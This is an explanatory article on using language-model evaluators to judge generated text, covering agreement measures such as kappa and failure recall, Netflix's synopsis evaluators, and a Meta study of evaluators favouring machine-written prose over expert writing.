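# Language-model evaluators and human experts in the quality review of generated text

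## How a language model judges text and how its agreement with experts is measured

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that responds to written instructions. An evaluator is a language model used to judge text; much of the literature calls it an LLM judge. Companies that generate text in bulk, such as product descriptions, summaries or replies to customers, use evaluators because their staff cannot read everything. Older automatic measures help little because most of them count the words a text shares with a reference answer, and a complaint or a film synopsis rarely has a single reference answer.

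Human experts still take part in quality review. An expert is someone with professional knowledge of the field or craft, such as a staff writer or a physician. Many studies rely on trained raters, who apply guidelines that experts wrote. Papers often call both groups "humans", which makes the papers' figures look more comparable than they are.

### What an evaluator receives and returns

The prompt for an evaluator contains the text to be judged, the context that the judgment needs (a customer's question, a source article) and a rubric. The rubric gives the criteria in writing, with rules and often examples. Each criterion is one quality, such as tone or factual accuracy, that the evaluator judges separately. The evaluator returns a score or verdict and usually a rationale, the written reason for it. A prompt for judging the tone of a customer-service reply might read:

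> A customer of a phone company wrote that she had been charged twice this month and that this was her second message about it. The draft reply is: "Refunds take ten working days. Please read the billing FAQ before contacting us again."
>
> Judge only the tone of the reply, not its facts. Answer PASS if it acknowledges the customer's problem and stays courteous. Answer FAIL if it ignores the problem, blames the customer or discourages her from writing. Give your reason in one sentence, then the verdict.

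The evaluator could reasonably write that the reply does not address the double charge and tells the customer not to write again, then give the verdict FAIL. A reviewer can see from this rationale which rule the evaluator cited, but the rationale does not prove what produced the verdict.

A prompt can set a pass/fail criterion or ask the evaluator to score a single text, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the evaluator receives two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between scoring and comparing. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring texts singly avoids this growth but may miss subtle differences, and the scores may shift when the underlying model changes.

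Comparison works well for choosing between two systems or two drafts, but a company deciding whether to publish a single draft needs a verdict on that draft alone. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, an undated survey for practitioners, recommends comparison for subjective qualities such as tone and persuasiveness, and direct judgment for more objective ones such as faithfulness to a source. It favours yes/no outputs where possible, because they make it easy to count the bad texts that an evaluator catches. A guide on hamel.dev, drawn from work with over 30 companies, lists uncalibrated 1–5 scores among the common mistakes, because nobody knows what separates a 3 from a 4.

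Any of these formats can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing the two answers to each question in both orders, for 20 trials in total. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, accepted a wrong answer in 14 trials. When the prompt also included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out without seeing the two answers, it did so in 3.

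### What experts still do

Experts decide what the rubric should reward. They also label the texts in a reference set (or golden set), and these labels are used to test the evaluator. Experts seldom get the criteria and labels right in one pass. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes EvalGen, a tool for building evaluators, whose designers observed that people revise their criteria as they grade and sometimes change earlier grades. One of the nine practitioners in the designers' user study wanted the tool to make people look at 20 examples before doing anything else.

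Experts also judge texts that the evaluator should not judge alone. Escalation means sending a text to a human expert instead of accepting the evaluator's verdict. A text may need escalation because the verdict is uncertain or because a mistake would cause serious harm, as in medical advice.

The remaining step is to check the evaluator by comparing its verdicts with those of experts, who judge a sample of the same texts, preferably without seeing its verdicts. The sample can also be used to correct the evaluator's average score. How much the comparison reveals depends on the measure used, and the best-known figure in the field is a poor guide to this.

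### The 2023 studies and the figure of 80%

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and collected answers from six chatbots. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better, and asked GPT-4 to judge the same pairs. On answers to the first part of each question, GPT-4 and a human made the same choice 85% of the time, and two humans did so 81% of the time. The often-quoted claim that evaluators agree with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, comes from this study.

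Those percentages exclude every pair that either side called a tie. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Each judgment was a single overall preference that combined accuracy, relevance and creativity. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can tell when a particular text has the wrong tone or a factual error.

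*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) scored single texts on one criterion at a time. The prompt stated the task and defined the criterion, such as coherence. The model then wrote its own evaluation steps, which the researchers added to the prompt along with the source article, the summary and a form with a blank for the score. Evaluators tended to return whole numbers and to repeat the same one, often a 3. To get finer scores, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. If a model puts 60% on 3 and 40% on 4, the score is 3.4.

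On SummEval, a public set of news summaries with human ratings, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the ratings. Rank correlation measures how closely two judges agree on the order of texts; 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The best earlier method had reached 0.474, and a common word-overlap measure 0.165. The steps the model wrote for itself contributed little, since the correlation without them was still 0.500. A correlation of about 0.5 leaves much room for mistakes on individual texts.

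### Agreement, kappa and failure recall

Suppose experts read 100 texts and fail 10 of them. An evaluator also fails 10, including 5 that the experts failed. Each therefore failed 5 texts that the other passed, and both passed the remaining 85.

Agreement is the share of texts on which two judges give the same verdict. If both judges fail the same 5 texts out of 100 and pass the same 85, their agreement is 90%. Agreement can be this high simply because most texts are good, since two judges who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything.

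Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here each judge passes 90% of the texts. If they did so at random, they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. By a widely used convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

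Failure recall is the share of human-failed texts that the evaluator also fails. In the example it is 5 out of 10, or 50%, so half of the bad texts would be released. Papers that treat a pass as the positive result call this quantity specificity. Flag precision is the share of the evaluator's flags that a human reviewer confirms as bad, which is also 50% here.

Two other invented evaluators, judging the same 100 texts, show how far these measures can part.

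| Evaluator | Texts it fails | Of these, failed by experts | Agreement | Kappa | Failure recall | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 50% | 50% |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0% | none to confirm |
| Strict | 30 | 10 | 80% | 0.41 | 100% | 33% |

The evaluator that passes every text is useless but still reaches 90% agreement. The strict evaluator has the lowest agreement and a slightly lower kappa than the first evaluator, but it catches every bad text, with 20 needless flags. Whether those extra flags are acceptable depends on how much harm a bad text would do and how much time the reviewers have, and kappa measures neither.

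The pattern in the first row occurs in practice. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes an early test in which gpt-3.5-turbo checked summaries against their source articles. It correctly labelled more than 95% of the consistent summaries but only 30–60% of the inconsistent ones.

### Why raw agreement overstates ability

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 evaluators from nine providers on three public test sets and collected about 541,000 judgments. The newest models were from March 2026. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with the human labels ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. An evaluator with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48.

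Chance correction seems to explain only part of that gap. With three possible verdicts and a chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. But the percentages leave out pairs that humans called ties, while the kappas appear to include them. The 2023 figures fit this reading, since 66% agreement with ties counted works out to a kappa of 0.49. The RewardBench results fit it too. Every pair in that test set has a winner, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels 94% of the time and had a kappa of 0.88, which is what chance correction alone would produce. The headline percentage on MT-Bench therefore overstates agreement, both because it includes matches that occur by chance and because it excludes ties.

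The choice of test set mattered at least as much. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 across the same 21 models. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Evaluators that seem equally good at predicting preferences can differ greatly in how well they check correctness, so a company learns little about how well an evaluator will judge its own texts from a ranking based on other texts.

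A model's consistency also doesn't show that it agrees with experts. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, its verdict changed on 19% of the MT-Bench pairs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports a similar gap across four domains, where seven evaluators averaged 0.945 on reliability but 0.319 on responsiveness to real changes in the quality being tested.

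Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa alongside any percentage, swapping the order of paired texts, repeating each run at least three times, and using at least two contrasting test sets. Their results come from English text and a single prompt template, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or restricted, so a production evaluator with reasoning enabled might do better or worse.

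### Agreement between experts as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.6 between an evaluator and an expert is hard to interpret without knowing how well experts agree with each other on the same texts. Suppose an evaluator reaches 0.6 with each of two staff writers judging tone. If the writers also reach 0.6 with each other, the evaluator agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other, and it makes no sense to require 0.9. If the writers reach 0.9 with each other, the evaluator is clearly worse than another writer would be. Low agreement between experts also suggests a problem with the rubric. The criterion may be vague, or competent people may differ on it, and changing the evaluator will not fix either problem.

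Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA made the most systematic use of this yardstick in *Judge's Verdict*. They compared 54 evaluators with three human annotators on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Both the evaluators and the annotators compared each answer with the known correct one and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The annotators were professionals with relevant knowledge who had passed a trial phase on set guidelines, so they fall somewhere between experts and trained raters. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801.

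The researchers first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 evaluators passed. Correlation alone is too lenient a test, because an evaluator can rank answers well while marking all of them too harshly. In the paper's illustration, an evaluator that scores every answer 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The researchers therefore also computed each evaluator's kappa with every annotator and checked whether the average was within one standard deviation of the humans' kappa with one another. They called the 23 evaluators that met this test "human-like", and another 4, which agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, "super-consistent". The other 9 met neither standard, including GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728.

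Comparing models with human agreement is sound, but the labels "super-consistent" and "human-like" deserve less weight. Three annotators form only three pairs, which is little data for estimating a standard deviation. The groups also overlap, since one "super-consistent" model had a kappa of 0.804 and one "human-like" model had 0.806. Han and colleagues leave open whether unusually high agreement is desirable. An evaluator with such high agreement may filter out human mistakes, or it may miss subtleties over which careful people differ. Human disagreement has both sources. Zheng and colleagues report that when MT-Bench labellers saw a GPT-4 judgment that contradicted their own, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases.

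The range of agreement between pairs of experts is more informative than the average. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares three evaluators with the pooled labels of five experts. On the validity of a proposed law, one evaluator's kappa was 0.82, at the bottom of the range for pairs of experts (0.82–0.91). On a five-level score for the law's structure, its kappa was 0.84, within the experts' range of 0.74–0.90. This second kappa was weighted to penalise near misses lightly. The evaluator's score matched the pooled expert score exactly only two thirds of the time, but was within one level of it 98.5% of the time.

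An evaluator's measured agreement with humans depends on which humans did the rating. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries. One evaluator's scores correlated 0.43–0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, but only 0.03–0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings just as poorly, so the low correlation was not due to a weak evaluator. One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. The two panels were consistently measuring different things, and "agreement with humans" could mean agreement with either panel.

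A language-model evaluator judges alone, so it is fairer to compare it with experts who did the same. The SummEval experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa for more than two judges), was 0.41 after the independent first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and 0.71 after the second.

Two qualified people sometimes apply different standards, and the organisation has to choose which to use. Averaging their judgments hides that choice. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four evaluators were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 answers. A health service that adopted the stricter clinician's standard would have to treat the evaluators' safety rates as optimistic.

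## Netflix synopses: scoring tone, clarity, precision and factuality to writers' standards

Netflix has hundreds of thousands of synopses, the short descriptions subscribers read before deciding whether to watch a film or series. Most series have several, and Netflix chooses which one each subscriber sees. In *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alessio, Taylor and Wolfe (2026) describe the evaluators Netflix built to check synopses against its writing guidelines, and report more than 85% agreement between the evaluators and the writers.

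The evaluators cover four criteria from a longer rubric. ZenML's *Automated Synopsis Generation Pipeline with Human-in-the-Loop Quality Control* (2025), a summary of an earlier Netflix talk, explains them. Tone is whether the synopsis has Netflix's voice and suits the title, so that a horror film doesn't sound like a children's show. Clarity is whether it reads easily, precision is whether it contains actual plot (unrelated to flag precision), and factuality is whether it is accurate.

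### How the writers came to agree

Netflix began with about 1,000 varied synopses. Three expert writers scored each one and explained their scores, but they often disagreed. The team then ran calibration rounds of about 50 synopses each, examining where the writers' scores differed and revising the guidelines. After eight rounds, the writers agreed about 80% of the time.

Alessio and colleagues give particular credit to replacing a 1–4 scale with pass/fail scores, letting writers refer to past examples, and keeping a searchable taxonomy of common errors.

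On a 1–4 scale, two writers who agree that a synopsis is good enough to publish may still give it different scores, one a 3 and the other a 4. Pass/fail scores limit disagreement to whether the synopsis meets the standard, which is what the guidelines need to settle. However, an adequate synopsis and an excellent one get the same score. That matters little for finding synopses that need fixing, but it makes the scores a poor guide to which of two acceptable synopses is better.

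A writer who isn't sure whether a pun is too flippant for a crime drama can check past examples to see how the group ruled on a similar one. The taxonomy probably helped by settling which criterion an error belongs to. If one writer marks a vague sentence as a clarity failure and another marks it as a precision failure, their scores differ on both criteria even though they noticed the same fault.

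Netflix doesn't report how much each change contributed, but raw agreement would probably have risen with the shorter scale even if the writers had learned nothing from one another. Two people who pick at random from four equally likely scores match 25% of the time, and with two equally likely scores they match 50% of the time.

Hamel Husain, who wrote the guide on hamel.dev, also favours yes/no verdicts with written reasons, but he would have used one writer instead of three. According to Willison's (2024) summary of his advice in *30th October 2024*, one expert is better than many because the scores stay consistent. With one writer, Netflix would not have needed the eight rounds, but the evaluators would have learned one person's taste, and nobody would have found out which guidelines the rest of the team read differently. Calibration is more worthwhile for a company with a house style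 that many writers must follow than for a small firm where one person decides what good output looks like.

### The model that merged the writers' labels

Even with 80% agreement, many synopses lack a clear verdict. If three writers judge each synopsis and the 80% is an average over pairs of writers, they must split two to one on 30% of the synopses. Each split makes two of the three pairs disagree, and two thirds of 30% gives the 20% disagreement rate.

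Netflix had several writers score each synopsis and used a language model guided by the rubric to combine their scores into a single label for each criterion. Writers then reviewed the cases with substantial disagreement. The resulting reference set contains about 600 synopses with pass/fail labels and explanations.

A majority vote would also have produced a single label. The advantage of a model is presumably that it can consider the writers' reasons. If two writers fail a synopsis under a rule no longer in the guidelines, a majority vote keeps their mistake, while a model with the current rubric might correct it.

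The drawback is that the reference labels no longer reflect only the experts' judgment. Netflix tests a language model's rubric scores against labels that come partly from a language model applying the same rubric. If both make the same mistake in applying a rule, the test counts it as agreement. The risk is greatest if the same model did both jobs, and Alessio and colleagues don't say whether it did.

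This could inflate the results by an amount that depends on how many labels the model determined. It probably changed few labels where all the writers agreed. If, for example, it settled half of the split cases, or 15% of the reference set, without a writer's review, the effect could be larger. If the evaluator matched the model's label on 90% of those synopses but would have matched the writers' majority on only 60%, the measured agreement would be 4.5 points too high. That is nearly the whole gap between the writers' 80% and the evaluators' 85%.

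These numbers are invented, and the true effect may be much smaller. Netflix could check by asking writers to judge a sample of the split cases without seeing the model's label. It could also report accuracy separately for the synopses on which every writer agreed, since the merging model matters least there.

### One evaluator for each criterion

A single prompt that covered every criterion performed poorly, so Netflix wrote a separate prompt for each criterion and ran them all on the same model. Each prompt contains the facts about the show needed to judge its criterion and a summary of the relevant guidelines. The model writes an explanation before giving a pass/fail score.

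Small changes in a prompt's wording can change an evaluator's verdicts, so Netflix searched for good wordings with Automatic Prompt Optimization. In this method, a program runs a prompt on labelled examples, has a model describe the errors and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the versions that score better. The team used about 300 samples for the search, then refined the best prompts by hand with a model's help.

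The prompts from this stage worked well for precision but poorly for clarity. That is plausible, since it is easier to write a rule for whether a synopsis contains any plot than for whether it reads easily. Alessio and colleagues don't say whether the 300 samples overlap with the 600 in the reference set. If they overlap, the reported accuracies partly measure how well the search fitted those synopses.

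Many of the remaining errors came from poor reasoning about subjective cases. The team tried short, medium and long rationales for tone. Medium rationales worked clearly better than short ones, and long ones were only slightly better than medium. Placing the rationale before the score matters because a model generates text in sequence, so the score can depend only on reasoning that is already written.

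Long rationales are hard to read, however, and the writers rely on them when they check a verdict. Netflix therefore lets the model reason at any length and then summarise its reasoning briefly before giving the score, a method it calls tiered rationales. Accuracy on tone rose from 86.55% to 87.85%. On 600 synopses that would be about eight more correct verdicts, which could be due to chance, so the readable summary is the better reason to adopt the method.

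The team also ran some evaluators five times on each synopsis and took the rounded average of the scores. For pass/fail scores, this is the majority verdict. Voting this way reduces random errors but makes systematic ones worse. If a single run is right 80% of the time on some kind of synopsis, and the runs err independently, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if the model misjudges a synopsis so consistently that a single run is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right just 16% of the time.

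Combining five runs clearly improved scoring for tone and clarity but not for precision. The precision evaluator writes short rationales, and its scores hardly varied from run to run, so a majority vote could change little. Longer rationales made the scores vary more, so consensus scoring seems to correct some of the instability they introduced. Runs can also be combined without a majority vote. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes panels at the education company MagicSchool that flag a text only when every run fails it.

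Netflix also tried reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Accuracy on tone rose as the team allowed more reasoning, and at the highest setting it was higher than with tiered rationales. The team still left these models out of the final system because they cost significantly more to run and improved accuracy only slightly.

### Judging an invented synopsis

Imagine a slow drama about grief, set in Porto. Its main character, Ines, suspects that someone killed her brother, who drowned. Marta Holm directed it, and she has one Emmy nomination but no win. The draft synopsis reads:

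> Harbor pilot Ines Duarte thinks her brother's drowning was no accident. Grab your life jacket for a wild, wet romp through Lisbon, from Emmy-winning director Marta Holm.

The tone evaluator receives the synopsis, the show's genre, a short description of the show, and the tone guidelines. In its long reasoning, it might write that the first sentence is sober and that playful language suits some titles, but that the second sentence jokes about life jackets just after mentioning a drowning. The summary for the writers could read, "The synopsis makes light of a death that the series treats seriously." If four of the five runs give a fail (0) and one gives a pass (1), the average of 0.2 rounds to 0 and the synopsis fails on tone.

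Netflix checks factuality with four evaluators, which it calls agents. Each checks one kind of fact and receives only the source material needed for it. A plot check needs a script or plot summary, for example, while an awards check needs only a list of awards. The team had found that too much context or too many criteria in one prompt reduced accuracy.

| Agent | Source material | Finding | Score |
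|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | Plot summary | Ines does suspect that her brother's death was no accident | 1 |
| Metadata, such as genre, location and release date | Catalogue entry | The series takes place in Porto, not Lisbon | 0 |
| Talent, on and off screen | Credits | Holm directed the series | 1 |
| Awards | Awards list | Holm received a nomination but did not win | 0 |

The lowest of the four scores becomes the final score, so this synopsis fails. Another model combines the four rationales into one explanation that shows the writer that both the city and the award need correcting. Averaging would be a bad rule here because, if the award were the only error, the average would be 0.75, which rounds up to a pass despite the false claim.

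The minimum rule also makes false alarms more common overall. If each of the four agents independently fails 3% of accurate synopses, together they reject about 11% of them. Alessio and colleagues report that splitting the task still improved accuracy significantly, and that tiered rationales and repeated runs within each agent improved it further.

### Synopses that are true but misleading

All four agents could pass a synopsis that gives the wrong idea of a show. Netflix took up this problem in a second post, *Fact-Checking at Scale*, as reported in *Netflix controlla con l'IA le trame scritte con l'IA* (Notarianni, 2026). The post's examples are invented synopses of the first season of *Bridgerton*, a period romance. One describes the gossip writer Lady Whistledown correctly but implies that the whole series revolves around her. Another has Daphne and the duke falling in love at once,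 when their romance starts as an arrangement of convenience. Netflix distinguishes the literal truth of each statement from what a new viewer would infer.

Netflix set out to replace a service that gave a reasoning model all the material on a title, ran it five times, and rejected the synopsis if any run failed it. Each run could involve more than 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so one synopsis could require over half a million. According to Notarianni, the model sometimes objected to trivial details, such as an adjective that described magic but did not appear in the dialogue, and accepted wording that changed the meaning of the plot.

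The one-fail rule, which rejects a synopsis if any run fails it, makes false alarms much more common. If a single run wrongly fails an accurate synopsis 10% of the time, and the runs are independent, five runs under this rule reject it 41% of the time, while a majority vote rejects it about 1% of the time. The rule also catches more bad synopses. If a single run detects an error 60% of the time, at least one of five detects it 99% of the time, compared with 68% for a majority. The gain is smaller in practice because repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Netflix found that repetition helped little when the reasoning started from the same wrong idea.

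The new service starts with two evaluators, one for literal errors and one for misleading implications. According to *Netflix TechBlog*, thenote.app's summary of the post, their verdict stands if their confidence is high. If it is low, another model looks for weak points in their rationales, such as assumptions and doubts, and turns each into a claim for a further evaluator to check.

Suppose the romance synopsis first receives a pass, and the rationale depends on the couple falling in love when they meet. The claim to check would be "Daphne and the duke fall in love at their first meeting". The plot summary contradicts it, so the verdict can change to a fail. If the rationale for a fail leaves open whether a disputed phrase is accurate, and the check confirms that it is, the service can drop the objection and change the verdict to a pass. Uncertain cases go to more evaluators rather than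 to an expert writer.

Netflix reports that the new service costs 52.4% less per synopsis. Failure recall rose from 0.77 to 0.86, so 14 of every 100 synopses with factual problems would get through instead of 23. Some of that gain may come from stricter judging, which would also reject more of the accurate synopses. The overlap between the service's rationales and those written by people also rose, from 69% to 82%. This is useful where writers act on the rationales, because a writer given the wrong reason for a correct fail can end up changing the wrong sentence.

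The two posts are not fully consistent. In April, Netflix described four narrow agents and a final system without reasoning models, but the service it later replaced used a single reasoning model that received all the material at once. Perhaps the company changed its factuality check in between, or ran two systems. Either way, the savings and the recall of 0.77 apply to the reasoning-model service, not to the four agents.

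### Comparing 85% with the writers' 80%

The evaluators' agreement with the reference set is over 85%, higher than the 80% that writers appear to reach with one another. This doesn't show that the evaluators judge synopses better than a writer does, because each reference label merges the verdicts of several writers. Merging evens out the writers' individual quirks, which makes the label easier to match than any one writer's verdict.

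The writers would also score above 80% against a merged label. If pairs of writers in a group of three agree 80% of the time on average, and the majority sets the label, the three split on 30% of synopses. The average writer is outvoted in a third of those splits, or 10% of all synopses, and so matches the majority 90% of the time.

That figure makes the writers look more reliable than they are, because each one's vote helps to form the majority. A fourth writer without a vote would match the majority about 86% of the time, assuming all four are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. On these assumptions, an evaluator at 85% is about as good as an additional writer. That would be a good result for a system that can read the whole catalogue, provided the merging model did not inflate the evaluator's score. Han and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each evaluator with every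 annotator separately, and Netflix could do the same with its writers' individual scores.

Both percentages also depend on how many synopses pass. Alessio and colleagues measure the evaluators by accuracy, which they consider sufficient because the scores are pass/fail. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* warns against relying on accuracy alone, since an evaluator that passes everything can score well. The next table converts the two Netflix percentages into kappa for different pass rates, assuming that both judges pass the same share of synopses.

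| Share of synopses that pass | Kappa at 80% agreement | Kappa at 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 90% | −0.11 | 0.17 |

An accuracy of 85% is substantial agreement if half of the synopses in the reference set pass, but little better than chance if nine in ten do. Professional writers presumably produce mostly acceptable synopses, but Netflix may have chosen a set with more failures than its catalogue has. Failure recall for each criterion would show what share of bad synopses the evaluator misses, as it does for the later factuality service. The published result for tone, where the writers' judgment is hardest to replace, is an accuracy of 87.85%.

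### Testing the scores against viewing behaviour

Netflix also checked whether the evaluators' scores predict two measures of subscriber behaviour. Take fraction is how often people who see a synopsis start watching the title, and abandonment rate is how often people who start a title stop soon afterwards. Netflix had earlier confirmed in randomised experiments that both measures can stand in for whether subscribers stay with the service.

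The two measures need to be used together, because a synopsis that falsely mentions a serial killer might persuade many people to start watching a series that they would soon abandon.

A popular series attracts viewers whatever its synopsis says, so comparing synopses from different shows would reveal little. The team instead compared synopses of the same show, and related differences in their scores to differences in their performance:

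difference in performance = β × difference in evaluator score + error

The differences are in units of each show's standard deviation, so that shows with large swings don't dominate. β is the average relation across shows, and it should be positive for take fraction and negative for abandonment. The team's margins of error also account for synopses of the same show not being independent.

Precision and clarity predicted viewing behaviour especially well. A weighted score combining all the criteria predicted both more starts and less abandonment. The team designed it to get as much signal as possible from the viewing data. If the team chose the weights using the same data it tested them on, the score would predict less well for new shows.

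These results are correlations. Netflix can measure the effect of showing subscribers one synopsis rather than another, but nobody assigned the evaluators' scores at random, and Alessio and colleagues acknowledge that they lack clean experimental variation. A synopsis that passes on precision may also be longer or mention a famous actor, and either could attract viewers. In a direct test, a writer would correct only the fault the evaluator found, and Netflix would then show the old and new versions to randomly chosen subscribers.

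The viewing data also cannot replace the writers' standard. Netflix may want a consistent voice even if it has no effect on whether people watch, and a tone evaluator that agrees with the writers would still be useful for that purpose. It would help to know whether the writers' own scores predict viewing better than the evaluators' scores do. If so, the evaluators' scores fail to capture something that matters to subscribers as well as to writers.

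### Where writers meet the evaluators' verdicts

Netflix uses the evaluators while people are still working on a synopsis, and says this lets it fix problems weeks or months before a show appears. The 2025 talk that ZenML summarises describes a related use in which language models also write the first drafts. One model summarises subtitles, scripts and audio descriptions, and another drafts synopses from the summary. Five evaluators then check each draft. Four cover the criteria described above, though the talk calls factuality "accuracy", and the fifth checks grammar and style rules.

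A draft must pass all five evaluators before a writer can call it up. The speaker said writers shown unfiltered output would "probably run away". The filter also catches whole batches that went wrong because the source material was poor. If each evaluator wrongly fails 5% of good drafts, independently of the others, together they discard about 23% of them. This loss is small when a model can write another draft, but it would be much larger if people had written the discarded synopses.

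Writers edit or reject the drafts that pass the evaluators, and editors check the result. The evaluators miss some spoilers that a writer spots at once. To limit spoilers for series, Netflix gives the drafting model source material from only the first one or two episodes. By the time of the talk, the company had hired more writers, and they produced more synopses because they no longer started from scratch.

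Netflix records the writers' edits and rejections, the editors' objections and the viewing data, and plans to train models on them. These records give it a steady supply of expert judgments on drafts that the evaluators passed, but contain nothing about the drafts they failed, because no writer sees those. Netflix would have to send writers a random sample of the failed drafts to learn how many good ones it discards.

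## Meta's test on research papers: evaluators that prefer machine prose to expert prose

Netflix could check its evaluators against writers who had scored the same synopses. This check matters most when an evaluator judges the style of machine-written text, because evaluators often rate that text above human writing. Researchers at Meta measured this preference on research papers, then tried to remove it by changing the rubric. They announced their work in September 2026 and published the full paper a month later.

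### A machine-written section against the original

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) from each of a set of published computer-science papers. A model read the rest of the paper and wrote a replacement. Without a length limit, models wrote two or three times as much as the original authors, so the researchers asked for roughly the original length. An evaluator then read the paper with both versions of the section, unlabelled, and picked the one it judged better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as evaluator.

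The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the evaluator picked the same version twice. Depending on which model wrote and which judged, the machine version won for 33 to 44 of the 52 sections (63.5% to 84.6%) in the researchers' small collection of highly rated papers. The remaining cases were not all wins for the human author, because they include verdicts that changed with the order.

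Adding a rubric strengthened the evaluators' preference for machine prose. GPT-5.6 wrote a general instruction for producing rubrics, and a model followed it to write one for each missing section. Under these rubrics, the machine version scored higher than the expert version every time.

The rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. Suppose a paper presents a new way to predict bus delays. The author's introduction explains why timetables mislead passengers and what earlier methods miss. The machine's introduction also lists the three cities studied, the structure of the model and the exact drop in error. The machine's introduction scores higher on a checklist, although those details belong later in the paper.

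### Is the published version always better?

Meta counts every machine win as the evaluator's mistake, but no person compared the machine sections with the originals. Publication is weak evidence of good prose, since reviewers mainly assess the research. The researchers did select for writing quality, but they did it by having a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, rate 400 papers and keeping the top 13. The expert standard therefore rests partly on a model's ratings. This selection also makes the result more striking, because even the human papers that a model rated highest lost to machine text.

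Readers do sometimes prefer a machine's version. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific passages with a model's attempts to improve them. They tended to find the model's versions clearer and more exciting, but preferred the original in a substantial share of cases.

Preferences between human and machine prose also depend on the reader's expertise. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had three models and 28 writers with graduate training imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from a prompt. After the models were trained on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the machine writing in 62% of cases. Lay judges preferred the machine writing under both conditions.

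Some of the machine's wins in Meta's test may therefore be deserved. But when people and evaluators have judged the same texts, the evaluators have favoured machine writing far more strongly. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people scored human and machine stories about equally on 9 of 11 qualities, while a model scored them significantly differently on all 11 and strongly favoured the machine stories. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, but the evaluator gave them a rating of 310, against 2,490 for drafts by GPT-5.2. On this scale, borrowed from chess, a 400-point gap means about ten wins for every loss.

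### How Meta aligned the rubrics with expert writing

Netflix's writers spent eight rounds agreeing on pass/fail criteria. Meta's method needs expert texts but no new expert ratings. It repeatedly revises the meta-prompt, the instruction that a model follows when it writes a rubric for a particular section. Each round has four steps:

1. A model reads the paper without the missing section and writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria.
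2. An evaluator scores the human and machine versions on each criterion, from 0 to 10.
3. A program combines the scores and subtracts the machine's average from the human average.
4. Another model sees this gap, the results for each example and a one-line reason for each score. It then rewrites the meta-prompt to widen the gap in favour of the human texts.

With wᵢ as the weight of a criterion and sᵢ as its score, the combined score is:

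score = (Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ) × length penalty

The penalty does nothing if the text has 88–115% of the target length. Outside that range it reduces the score, eventually to zero.

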